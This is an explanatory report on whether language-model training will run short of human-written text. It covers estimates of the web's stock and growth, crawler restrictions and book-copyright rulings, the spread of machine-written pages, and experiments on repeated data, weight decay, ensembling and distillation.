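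Training compute may also grow more slowly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, and training compute cannot grow faster than the supply of chips forever. If its growth slowed to that rate at the start of 2027, the central date would move from late 2027 to mid-2028. The formula also assumes that developers use all their training compute for next-token prediction, so any compute used for other kinds of training postpones the date further.

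Progress would continue after demand reached the stock, because developers could train larger models on the same dataset, which Villalobos and colleagues call undertraining. They calculate that, with 300 trillion tokens, undertraining could match the gains from up to 100 times more compute under normal scaling, but would require 100 to 1,000 times more compute. They expect it to sustain progress, at a slowing rate, for three to six years.

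On the corrected Chinchilla fit, unlimited text would lower the loss of a compute-optimal model trained on 300 trillion tokens by only 0.011 nats, and unlimited size would lower it by only 0.013. Both figures come from extrapolating far beyond the original experiments and counting repeated text as new, but they suggest that the two limits from the first section, a shortage of text and a shortage of things to learn from it, may arrive at about the same time.

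### How fast the stock grows

The assumed growth of 0 to 10% a year is a compromise between conflicting indicators. Internet traffic grew by 24% in 2016, but most traffic comes from people reading and watching rather than writing. The number of internet users grows by 2% to 4% a year. The size of Google's index, measured using sample words, has not clearly grown in a decade. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that new pages may only be replacing dead ones, since 2% to 16% of links break each year, or that Google may keep its index at a fixed size by dropping the least useful pages.

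Common Crawl's monthly releases offer a more direct check, because each one counts the addresses its crawler had never visited. Common Crawl's *November 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) reports 636 million new addresses, and the announcements for December 2025 and February, May and June 2026 report 783, 626, 668 and 479 million. At this average rate, twelve releases a year would add 7.7 billion addresses, or about 10% of the 75 billion that Villalobos and colleagues counted. At 7,000 bytes a page and with 20% of the text usable, that is less than 3 trillion tokens a year, whereas the compute-based demand curve rises by about 80 trillion tokens during 2026.

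The count of new addresses in each Common Crawl release is a rough measure of how much people write. An address can be new to the crawler even if the page is years old or its text also appears elsewhere. Each release also contains only 2.1 to 2.3 billion pages, so the count depends partly on how many pages Common Crawl chooses to fetch.

Old text also disappears from the live web. Pew Research Center found that a quarter of the webpages that existed at some point between 2013 and 2023 are no longer accessible. A developer with copies from an old crawl can still train on those pages, but a new crawl could not recover them.

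### How reliable the page count and the quality filter are

The page count depends on numbers that Google reports without explanation. Villalobos and colleagues got theirs through a programming interface, which returns about twice as many results as Google's website does for the same words. Using the website's figures would halve the estimated stock. But the estimate could also be too low, because Common Crawl may underrepresent languages other than English. About 45% of its pages are in English, while one group that studies languages online estimates that only 20% of web content is. If the lower figure is right and Common Crawl has missed the additional non-English pages, the true stock is 2.25 times larger. Either correction would move the date in the table above by about a year.

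The quality filter is harder to test because Villalobos and colleagues found no accepted measure of quality. They call one dataset better than another if it produces a better model at a similar size. In 2022 they estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expected developers to use it up by 2024. Two years later they had raised the estimate about fivefold because filtered web pages had proved as good as books and scientific papers, and by a further factor of two to five because training on repeated text had been found to work.

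The FineWeb dataset provides some support for the present range of 10% to 40%. According to *ExPe* (2025), which used part of FineWeb in its experiments, the dataset contains over 15 trillion tokens of cleaned, deduplicated English text from Common Crawl. If 45% of Common Crawl's 130 trillion tokens are English, FineWeb kept about a quarter of them. But that share depends on what FineWeb's makers chose to keep, and a team with less text to choose from might accept pages they rejected.

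### Uneven supply and the open collections

A global total doesn't show how much the supply of text differs between languages. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports figures from the internet tracker W3Techs in which Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, compared with 49% for English, 6% for Spanish and 5% for Japanese. If Chinese pages are as long as others and pass the filter as often, the indexed web contains about 1.3 trillion usable tokens of Chinese. That is less than a tenth of what a compute-optimal training run of 10²⁶ FLOP requires.

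The figure for the open web understates how much text exists in Chinese, since much of it is on platforms such as WeChat and Douyin that do not share data with outside developers. In 2026 China's National Data Administration published a plan to build high-quality training datasets by the end of 2028. La Nación's *El régimen chino quiere moldear a su medida los modelos* describes datasets in more than two dozen fields, including scientific research and manufacturing, and says the country's existing data are scattered among companies and government agencies. A Chinese model can also learn from English text, so the shortage mainly affects knowledge written down only in Chinese.

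Supply is also uneven across fields. The best guide is the size of the collections that anyone can download. Besides FineWeb, these include FinePDFs, which the AI company Hugging Face extracted from PDF files; The Stack v2, which contains public computer code; MegaMath, which contains mathematical text, some of it written by models; and the scanned Harvard Library books that *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) describes.

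| Collection | Year | Main content | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 2024 | English web pages | 15 trillion |
| FinePDFs | 2025 | PDF files in 1,733 languages | 3 trillion |
| The Stack v2 | 2024 | Computer code | 0.9 trillion |
| MegaMath | 2025 | Mathematics | 0.37 trillion |
| Institutional Books 1.0 | 2025 | Scanned library books | 0.24 trillion |

The four specialised collections together hold less than a third as much text as FineWeb. A developer who wanted mathematics to make up a tenth of a 15-trillion-token run would have to train on all of MegaMath four times. Private companies may hold more specialised text, but their supply is also limited because far fewer people write proofs than product pages.

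Books provide long stretches of text that most web pages lack. Harvard's collection comprises 1,075,899 scanned volumes, and more than 629,000 of them contain over 100,000 tokens each. The theory of Cagnetta and colleagues implies that much of the remaining learning signal lies in distant context. If so, these long texts could provide more signal per token than short pages. However, scanning yielded no text or fewer than 100 tokens for about 7% of the volumes.

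The world's books would add only about a third as many tokens as the usable web contains. Google's engineers counted about 130 million distinct books in 2010. At Harvard's average of roughly 230,000 tokens a volume, those books would contain about 30 trillion tokens.

### Access: crawlers, courts and licences

Website owners can put much of the existing text off limits, usually with robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a site automated crawlers should avoid. Following it is voluntary. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined these files and the terms of service of 14,000 web domains, and estimated how much of C4, an older web dataset that many developers have trained on, was restricted. Within a year, site owners had fully closed off at least 5% of C4's text, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service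 restricted crawling for 45% of C4.

Losing 45% of the stock would bring the date in the table forward by about nine months. The loss in quality could be worse than that in quantity, because the sites that restrict crawlers include many of the best-maintained ones. Developers mainly lose access to new text, since they can keep the copies they made before the restrictions.

Site owners have a commercial reason to refuse AI crawlers, because AI companies fetch many pages for each visitor they send back. Heffernan's *AI Is Taking What You Publish and What You Type*, a page promoting a private AI service, cites measurements by the network company Cloudflare. In June 2026, 52% of crawler requests on Cloudflare's network were for AI training, up from 22% in spring 2025. In July 2025, Anthropic's crawler fetched 38,000 pages for every visitor Anthropic sent back to a site, and OpenAI's fetched about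 1,091 for every visitor OpenAI sent back.

Between November 2025 and June 2026, the number of hosts in a Common Crawl release fell from 45.2 million to 40.8 million, and the compressed plain text shrank by 15%. More sites blocking crawlers could explain this, but so could a change in which sites Common Crawl visits.

The main obstacle to using books so far has been how developers obtained them. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US federal judge ruled in June 2025 that training a model on books was fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. The judge found that it had downloaded more than seven million of them. If they averaged about 140,000 tokens each, as books in the pirated collection Books3 do, they would contain about 1 trillion tokens, including duplicates. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or around $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000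 works. In a similar case, also in June 2025, another judge ruled in Meta's favour, mainly because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence that its models harmed the market for their books, so other authors could win with better evidence.

If the fair-use part of *Bartz* stands, a developer can buy books and scan them. Seven million copies at $20 each would cost $140 million, less than a tenth of the settlement. But the ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the law differs between countries.

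Licences give developers access to text that is not sold in shops. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google had agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its content. A large developer can afford such deals, but they mostly cover text that already exists. Paying people to write more would cost far more. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

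### Machine-written pages

A growing share of new web pages contains AI-written text, so counting pages increasingly overstates the supply of human text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl releases between 2019 and August 2026. They ran AI-text detectors on the pages and used pages from before 2022 and texts of known origin to correct for the detectors' errors. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages with usable text contained AI-generated or AI-edited writing. That share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

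The share was 32.8% among English-only pages and 17.0% among pages with no English. It was 29.5% on .com addresses and about 6% on .edu and .gov. Most of the increase came from small businesses, local organisations and personal sites that few important sites link to.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found a much lower share, with only 10% of their English pages from July 2026 showing significant signs of AI authorship. They also sampled Common Crawl and used one of the same detectors. They did not correct for pages that the detector missed, but this cannot easily explain the whole gap, because the detector would have had to miss about 70% of machine-written pages. The gap may also be partly due to Visokay and colleagues excluding pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removes 42% of Common Crawl's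 captures, and counting pages that AI had only edited. The true share for English probably lies between the two figures, and it depends on how much AI editing makes a page count as machine-written.

Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. That figure is less certain because, according to Pew Research Center's description of the method, only 10% to 15% of the sampled pages carry a publication date, and these may not be typical.

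Developers can filter out much of this text. In early 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the detector flagged about 1% of .com pages, so a filter based on it would discard very little human writing. It would also miss some machine-written pages, and detection may become harder as models improve. Text that developers collected before late 2022 contains almost no machine-written text.

The effect on growth is larger. Suppose the number of web pages grows by 10% in a year, the top of the range that Villalobos and colleagues assumed, while the machine-written share rises from 16% to 24%. For every 100 pages at the start, people wrote 84. A year later there are 110 pages, and people wrote about 84 of them. On these figures the number of human-written pages does not grow, so the dates for a constant stock are more realistic.

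## Experiments on training repeatedly on the same text

A developer who runs short of new text can train on the old text again. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that repeated passes could multiply the usable stock of text by up to five. Researchers measure how much a second, tenth or fortieth pass helps by training models that differ only in the number of passes over their data.

### What four passes and forty passes are worth

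*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of repeating a whole dataset. The researchers trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on text from the web dataset C4. Training runs used up to 900 billion tokens, including repeats, and up to 1,500 passes. Each smaller dataset was a subset of the larger ones, and the researchers reshuffled the data after each pass. They measured loss on held-out text because a model can lower its loss on repeated text just by memorizing it.

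In one comparison, models with 8.7 billion parameters each processed 178 billion tokens. The final loss was only 0.5% (about 0.01 nats) higher for a model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens than for one that saw 178 billion different tokens once. For models with 4.2 billion parameters, average scores on 19 language tasks did not differ significantly up to about four passes. At 44 passes, however, the loss started to rise partway through training.

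Muennighoff and colleagues turned these results into a formula. They assumed that each repeat of a token is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before, so the total value of all the repeats is a geometric series. With *U* unique tokens and *R* extra passes after the first, the model learns about as much as it would from *D′* tokens of new text, where

$$D' = U\left(1 + R^{*}\left(1-e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)\right).$$

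The constant *R\** controls how quickly repeats lose their value. A fit to 182 runs gave 15.39, so each repeat is worth about 6% less than the previous one.

| Passes | *R* | Effective tokens per unique token | Value of one more pass, compared with new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.73 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 15 | 10.58 | 0.37 |
| 40 | 39 | 15.17 | 0.08 |
| No limit | | 16.39 | 0 |

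Four passes over the same text are worth 93% as much as training on an equal amount of new text, and forty passes only 38%. Four passes over the 100 trillion usable tokens on the indexed web give an effective stock of 373 trillion, slightly more than the threefold increase that Villalobos and colleagues allowed for. Sixteen passes would give about 1,060 trillion, which would postpone the date when demand reaches the stock by about a year and a half at the growth in demand assumed in the previous section.

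Experiments with repetition also showed that a single pass leaves much unlearned. For a dataset of 100 million tokens, the compute-optimal model for one pass has about 7 million parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues cut the loss by more than half by training models with 20 to 60 times as many parameters for 20 to 60 passes. This took about 7,000 times as much compute, so it makes sense only when text is far scarcer than computing power.

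They also tried using computer code to make up for the shortage of text. Python could make up half of the training tokens without lowering scores on the natural-language tasks. They therefore expected that doubling a dataset with code and repeating it four times would work as well as having eight times as much unique text. That may work for a language with little text online, but there is too little code to double the text of the whole web. The Stack v2, a code dataset, has only 0.9 trillion tokens.

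### When more passes make the model worse

In the formula, *D′* can only grow with more passes, so the predicted loss never rises. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the actual loss rise in some runs, but they left most of those runs out of the fit. They argued that a developer can stop training before the loss rises, and that better regularization (techniques that discourage memorizing) would probably prevent the rise.

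Lovelace and colleagues studied the rise itself. They trained hundreds of models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens from FineWeb, for up to 16 passes. First they fitted the Chinchilla law to the single-pass runs. Then they used it to predict the other runs as if every repeated token were new, and measured how far the actual loss exceeded the prediction. The excess grew faster than the number of extra passes, and it was larger for bigger models and smaller datasets. Their simplest law adds one term for it:

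$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(U(1+R)\right)^{\beta}} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}.$$

The third term counts every repeated token as fully useful. The last term is the penalty for overfitting, which means learning details of the training text that don't carry over to other text. *R* makes the penalty zero for a single pass and larger with each repeat. *N/U* is the number of parameters per unique token, a rough measure of the model's capacity to memorize its data. *P* is a fitted constant that reflects how prone the training method is to overfitting, and it was 0.023 with standard settings.

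For a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens, going from 8 to 16 passes lowers the third term by 0.15 nats but raises the penalty by 0.23, so the model gets worse. Under this law, the best number of passes over those tokens is about 14 for a model with 125 million parameters, 8 for 250 million, and 3 for a billion.

The one-parameter penalty accounted for 95% of the variation in loss among the multi-pass runs, compared with 58% for the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues. A version with four fitted constants, which lets the penalty grow as separate powers of *R*, *N* and *U*, reached 99%. Both versions also did better than that formula on the earlier study's runs, including runs of up to 64 passes, but by a smaller margin.

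Fitting a law to past runs is easier than using it to choose good settings for new ones. Lovelace and colleagues therefore fixed the compute and the amount of unique text, used each law to calculate the best model size and number of passes, and trained models with those settings. For their own law, they used the version with four constants. These are the results for 500 million unique tokens.

| Compute (FLOP) | Law | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
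|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | Chinchilla | 390 million | 8 | 18.95 |
| 10¹⁹ | Muennighoff and colleagues | 550 million | 6 | 18.65 |
| 10¹⁹ | Lovelace and colleagues | 700 million | 5 | 18.48 |
| 2 × 10¹⁹ | Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| 2 × 10¹⁹ | Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| 2 × 10¹⁹ | Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

Doubling the compute under either of the older laws would have produced a worse model, because part of the extra compute would have gone into harmful repetition. Doubling it under the newer law produced a better model. The model size calculated from the newer law was nearly twice that of any model used to fit it, so this was a modest extrapolation.

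The results on 19 downstream tasks are less convincing. The newer law's models did better there too, by 0.04 to 0.06 bits per byte at the larger budget. But when Lovelace and colleagues trained the 700-million-parameter model a second time, its task average rose from 1.30 to 1.36 bits per byte, while its perplexity barely changed. The differences between the laws are therefore no larger than the difference between two runs of the same model.

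The damage from repetition also depends heavily on training settings. Weight decay, a common form of regularization, shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, so the model retains mainly the patterns that the data repeatedly reinforce. Raising it tenfold from the standard value cut *P* by about 70%. It also raised the loss of single-pass runs, so it helps only when text is scarce relative to compute. With 250 million unique tokens and 10¹⁹ FLOP, strong weight decay lowered perplexity from 23.13 to 20.34. This fits an earlier finding by Kim and colleagues that the best weight decay for scarce data can be ten times the usual setting.

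By comparison, switching to a more heavily filtered dataset changed *P* by only 5%. *P* was about an eighth as large for the runs of Muennighoff and colleagues, which used a different model design and different settings, so no single number of passes is safe for every model.

Later work supports the penalty but questions the advice drawn from it. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) compared several laws and found that one with an explicit overfitting term in *N*, *U* and *R* generally fit best. It also argues that Lovelace and colleagues' recommendations are suboptimal because the team kept training settings fixed across scales, using the same learning rate for its smallest and largest models, for example. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) proposes a law that couples model size and data size instead of adding separate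 terms for them. In experiments with models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this law fit repeated data substantially better than the Chinchilla form.

### Larger models or more passes?

The two main studies give opposite advice on how to use growing compute with a fixed dataset. Muennighoff and colleagues recommend using most of the extra compute for more passes over the data, with a smaller model than the Chinchilla law predicts is optimal. Lovelace and colleagues recommend a larger model and fewer passes.

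Muennighoff and colleagues base their advice on the second half of their formula, which discounts extra parameters in the same way as repeated tokens. Parameters beyond the compute-optimal number for one pass lose value at a rate set by another constant, *R\**<sub>*N*</sub>, fitted as 5.31. The constant for data is higher, at 15.39, so extra parameters lose their value sooner than extra passes, and under the formula adding passes helps more than adding parameters.

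Lovelace and colleagues found that the low *R\**<sub>*N*</sub> had mostly compensated for poorly fitting constants in the basic Chinchilla law. Muennighoff and colleagues had fitted those constants to data points from Hoffmann and colleagues, who also used C4 but a different tokenizer and training program. The constants explained only 71% of the variation among Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-pass runs, which involve no repetition, while constants fitted to those runs explained 99%. With the corrected constants, the fitted *R\**<sub>*N*</sub> rose from 5.31 to 3,294, so extra parameters lost almost none of their value and the optimal model size under the formula increased.

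This explains why the formulas disagree, but one experiment still supports the original advice. Muennighoff and colleagues tested their recommendation with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Their model had 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla law recommended, so it was trained for about ten passes over the data instead of seven, and it reached a lower loss. The corrected formula gives the opposite recommendation for the same 25 billion tokens, but Lovelace and colleagues did not train a model at that scale. The evidence favors Lovelace and colleagues' advice for datasets of a few hundred million tokens, but it is still unclear which advice is better for larger ones.

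### Repeating a small part of the data

Real datasets rarely repeat all their text equally often. Some documents appear many times because nobody removed the copies, and developers often repeat sources they consider especially good, such as Wikipedia. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at Anthropic studied uneven repetition in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022). They trained every model on 100 billion tokens. In the main experiments, 90% of these tokens were unique and the other 10% came from a small subset that the model saw repeatedly.

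The damage peaked at an intermediate number of repeats. For a model with 800 million parameters, the worst case was repeating a subset of 0.1% of the training tokens 100 times, which raised its loss on ordinary text almost to that of a model with 340 million parameters. Repeating a larger subset a few times, or a tiny one thousands of times, did little harm.

Hernandez and colleagues explain this with some rough arithmetic. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, and a model half its size about 2.2. Suppose the larger model memorizes the repeated tenth of its data perfectly, but uses so much of its capacity that it predicts everything else like the smaller model. Its average training loss is then

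$$0.9\times 2.2 + 0.1\times 0 = 1.98,$$

which is slightly below 2.0. Training therefore favours memorizing, even though the model becomes much worse on new text. If the subset is large and the repeats are few, the model cannot memorize it. If the subset is tiny, memorizing it takes up little capacity. The harm is greatest in between.

Repeated data can harm a model's ability to use its context more than its overall loss suggests. When only 3% of the training tokens were repeats, repetition reduced the model's effective size by at most 15% as measured by overall loss, but by up to a factor of three on a test of copying, in which the model had to predict a paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeated 11 times. The researchers linked the poorer copying to weaker induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it.

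These results seem to conflict with the finding that training on the same text four times does almost no harm, but the conditions were very different. The damaged model had 8 parameters for each token in the repeated subset and was trained on that subset 100 times. Muennighoff and colleagues' 8.7-billion-parameter model had 0.2 parameters per unique token and was trained on each token four times.

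### A scarce source inside plentiful text

A developer may also repeat a small source on purpose, to teach the model a language or subject with little text of its own. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, examined this in more than 2,000 training runs at Apple, with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. They mixed a limited amount of German, French, Swahili, mathematics or other specialised text into general web text that never repeated, and measured the loss on the scarce source. If the scarce source makes up a share *h* of all training tokens, the model sees it

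$$r = \frac{h\,D_{\text{total}}}{D_{\text{target}}}$$

times, where *D*<sub>target</sub> is the number of unique tokens in that source.

The best number of passes rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. With 50 million German tokens, the best share of German was 9.5% for the smallest model and 1.9% for one with 539 million parameters. At roughly 100 training tokens per parameter, both shares come to about 20 passes. Sedova and colleagues attribute this tolerance for repetition to the general text, whose steady supply of new examples acts as a form of regularization. Larger models began to overfit sooner, but they still reached a lower loss on German before that happened.

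This is compatible with the damage from repetition that Hernandez and colleagues found. Their repeated subset was an ordinary sample of the same text as the rest, so the model had little to gain from seeing it again, whereas German text in a mostly English dataset contains things the model cannot learn anywhere else. Sedova and colleagues also measured success on the scarce source, German, and the best mixture for German may not be the best for English.

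To predict the best mixture, they combined the general text with the formula for repeated tokens:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = (1-h)\,D_{\text{total}} + \tau\,D'_{\text{target}}.$$

The first part grows with every new token of general text. The second levels off as the repeats lose value, and τ measures how much a token of the scarce source is worth compared with a general one. The loss falls as a power of *D*<sub>eff</sub> and rises slightly in proportion to *h*. When fitted to the first half of training, this law explained 95% of the weighted variation in German loss in the second half. A version fitted to the smaller models explained 65% of the variation for the largest, so the law extrapolates better to longer training than to larger models.

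The experiments also show that filtering for quality can help even when the remaining text must be repeated, but that the best filter becomes looser as compute grows. Muennighoff and colleagues found that keeping the best quarter of C4 and repeating it about twice improved results on language tasks. Sedova and colleagues sorted web pages by quality and used the best ones as the scarce source. The top 1% contained only 26 million tokens and soon led to overfitting. A band of pages from roughly the top 5% gave the best results early in training, but a larger band reaching down to the top 10% overtook it after about 5 billion tokens. By 30 billion tokens, the larger band gave a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the top 1%.

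If models can be trained on 15 to 20 passes over specialised text without harm, the shortage of such text would ease considerably. Twenty passes over MegaMath, for example, would supply 7.4 trillion tokens, about half of a 15-trillion-token run. It is uncertain whether this would work for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, because the best number of passes fell as models grew when the length of training was held fixed.

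### From small models to frontier runs

These experiments isolate the effect of repetition well. For instance, Muennighoff and colleagues compared models of the same size that processed the same number of tokens from overlapping datasets, so little except repetition could explain the differences. The experiments' small scale is a much bigger problem than confounding. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 11,000 times as much compute as the 8.7-billion-parameter runs by Muennighoff and colleagues, and more than 3 million times as much as the largest test by Lovelace and colleagues.

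The compute-optimal model for 10²⁶ FLOP has about 910 billion parameters and trains on 18 trillion tokens. If the developer has only 4.5 trillion unique tokens, the model must make four passes over them. It then has 0.2 parameters per unique token, the same ratio as the 8.7-billion-parameter model that did almost as well with four passes as with new text. If overfitting depends only on this ratio and the number of passes, as the one-parameter penalty assumes, repetition should do little harm to the larger model too. The penalty is 0.014 nats with the *P* from FineWeb and 0.002 with the *P* from Muennighoff and colleagues' runs.

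The four-constant version fits the small runs better, yet it predicts a penalty of 0.38 nats, almost eight times the loss that unlimited new text could remove according to the corrected Chinchilla fit. The prediction is this large because, in this version, the penalty triples whenever the model and the dataset both become ten times larger. With the constants for strong weight decay, the same formula predicts only 0.0005 nats. These predictions differ by a factor of more than 700, so they cannot guide a frontier run, and Lovelace and colleagues say that they cannot confirm their exponents at that scale. Hernandez and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they extended their curves to models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The curves implied that seeing part of the data just twice could cause significant damage, but the researchers expected the real effect to be milder because such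 models train on more than 100 billion tokens.

*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) suggests that repetition may do less harm as datasets grow. It combines a mathematical analysis of linear regression, a much simpler learning problem, with language-model experiments in which larger datasets could be repeated more times. If this continues to frontier scale, a fixed *R\** of 15 understates how many times a developer can reuse trillions of tokens.

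Overtraining should help as well, because a smaller model has fewer parameters per unique token. A model of 200 billion parameters trained for four passes over 20.5 trillion tokens also uses about 10²⁶ FLOP, but its predicted penalty under the one-parameter law is only 0.0007 nats. A few passes over the data are therefore less risky for the heavily overtrained models that many developers now build than for a compute-optimal model trained with the same compute.

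## Experiments on learning more from a fixed amount of text

Most of the repetition experiments kept the usual training method and varied how often the model saw its text, but other researchers fix the text and change the method. They measure data efficiency, which is how many times as much text a reference method would need to reach the same loss. A data efficiency of 2 therefore lowers the loss as much as doubling the text would under the reference method.

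### Two hundred million tokens and unlimited compute

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model can get with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens from DCLM, a filtered web dataset. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained on that much text would have only 10 million parameters.

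With ordinary settings, both ways of using more compute failed. Extra passes lowered the loss at first and then raised it. A tenfold increase in model size improved the loss by less than 0.1 nats, and the largest model did worse than one with 600 million parameters. The best loss was 3.75.

The remedy was much stronger weight decay. At each training step, a parameter θ changes according to

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(g + \lambda\theta),$$

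where *g* is the correction from the gradient, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. Developers usually set λ to 0.1. For the largest model, the best value was 3.2, with a learning rate of 0.001. Each step then shrinks every parameter by 0.32%, so a parameter that the text stops reinforcing loses half its value in about 220 steps. With λ at 0.1, this would take about 6,900 steps, which is longer than the whole run of roughly 6,100. Strong weight decay can therefore erase the quirks of single documents before training ends, whereas the usual setting mostly leaves them in place. (The learning rate falls during a run, which slows the shrinking in both cases.)

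With λ, the learning rate and the number of passes tuned separately for each model size, larger models did better again. With *N* in billions of parameters, Kim and colleagues fitted

$$L = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}.$$

Doubling the model's size halves the gap between its loss and 3.43, the predicted loss of an infinitely large model. This result depended on tuning each model size separately. When the researchers reused the smallest model's best weight decay for the larger ones, the loss no longer fell steadily with size.

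### Averaging independently trained models

Ensembling lowers the loss further. The researchers train several models on the same text, each with different random starting parameters and a different document order, and average their scores for each possible next token. This amounts to taking the geometric mean of the models' probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1.

Suppose one model gives "rain" a probability of 0.5, "snow" 0.4 and "wind" 0.1, while another gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The geometric means are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to 0.9. Dividing by 0.9 raises "rain" to 0.56 and the other two to 0.22 each. Whichever word comes next, the ensemble's loss is lower than the average of the two models' losses by −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats. For *K* models with losses *L<sub>k</sub>* and probabilities *p<sub>k</sub>*, the general rule is

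$$L_{\text{ensemble}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k L_k + \ln Z, \qquad Z = \sum_v \prod_k p_k(v)^{1/K} \le 1,$$

where *v* runs over the vocabulary. *Z* equals 1 when the models agree completely and shrinks as they disagree, so an ensemble gains most from members that are good but make different errors.

Kim and colleagues use a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li to explain why the models in an ensemble disagree in useful ways. According to the theory, text often contains several clues to the same answer, and a single model tends to rely on one of them, while independently trained models rely on different ones. Two results fit this theory. The members of the best ensembles trained for twice as many passes with half the weight decay, which made each one worse on its own. Ten models trained jointly as one network beat a single model by only 0.02 nats.

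An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models reached a loss below 3.43, the lowest predicted for a single model of any size. The predicted loss for an ensemble with unlimited members of unlimited size is 3.17.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Data efficiency | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings, best model | 1 | Trained model |
| Strong weight decay, 1.4 billion parameters | 2.09 | Trained model |
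| Strong weight decay, unlimited size | 2.29 | Extrapolated |
| Ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models | 3.75 | Trained models |
| Unlimited ensemble of unlimited models | 5.17 | Extrapolated twice |

The reference method already includes repeated passes, so these gains are in addition to those from repetition. The figure of 3.75 is the strongest result for an ensemble that was actually trained. Converting its loss into an amount of text requires a fitted curve, but the equivalent 750 million tokens lie within the range the researchers tested.

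### From 1.6 billion tokens to trillions

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and found a more than fivefold gain at each size. They fitted a curve of the form *E* + *A*/*D*<sup>α</sup> to each method's best losses. The exponents α were between 0.23 and 0.24, and the loss floors *E* were between 1.89 and 1.96.

If two methods have the same floor and exponent, the gain stays constant at every scale. Let the reference method have the constant *A*<sub>1</sub> and the better method *A*<sub>2</sub>. The reference method matches the better one when it has *D′* tokens such that

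$$\frac{A_1}{D'^{\,\alpha}} = \frac{A_2}{D^{\alpha}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{D'}{D} = \left(\frac{A_1}{A_2}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

The amount of text cancels out of the formula. With a floor of 1.9 and an exponent of 0.235, the losses of 3.75 and 3.17 are 1.85 and 1.27 nats above the floor, and the formula gives a gain of 5.0. One argument for equal floors is that any sound method should reach the entropy of the text if it has unlimited text and compute.

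The inference is still fragile. At 15 trillion tokens, more than 9,000 times the largest experiment, the curves for the two methods are only 0.04 nats apart, while their fitted floors differ by up to 0.07 nats. The gain could grow without limit or vanish before that scale, depending on which method really has the lower floor.

A different formula changes the forecast far more. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* reports a similar set of runs, also on DCLM and with strong weight decay. For infinitely large models, its SoftQ law has a floor of 0.306 and an exponent of 0.125. The two laws for strong weight decay differ by about 0.4 nats at 200 million tokens. At 15 trillion tokens, SoftQ predicts a loss of about 1.0, while the law from Kim and colleagues predicts about 2.0. SoftQ also fit Kim and colleagues' own runs better than the Chinchilla form did, with a typical error one-fifth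 as large. Kim and colleagues advise treating their limits as rough estimates.

Compute is another obstacle. The models in the best ensemble each had seven parameters for every token of text. A developer who copied that ratio with 15 trillion tokens would need five models of 105 trillion parameters each. Training them for 16 passes, twice the best number for a single model of that relative size, would take about 7.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is roughly 7,600 times as much compute as a 10²⁶ FLOP run uses, and if training compute grew fivefold a year, closing that gap would take more than five years. Smaller ratios would need less compute but would also give less of the gain.

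### Cheaper ensembles

An ensemble of eight models also takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members. Distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", avoids most of this extra compute. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text without any prompt. They then trained a new model of the same size as each member on nine generated tokens for every real one. The ensemble's loss was 3.32 and the student's was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of that size, so the student kept 83% of the ensemble's gain.

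The generated text contains no facts that were missing from the original. But samples from the teacher show many continuations of each phrase, in proportion to the probabilities the ensemble assigns them, whereas a real document shows only one. The teacher generates text from scratch, unlike a model that rewrites existing documents.

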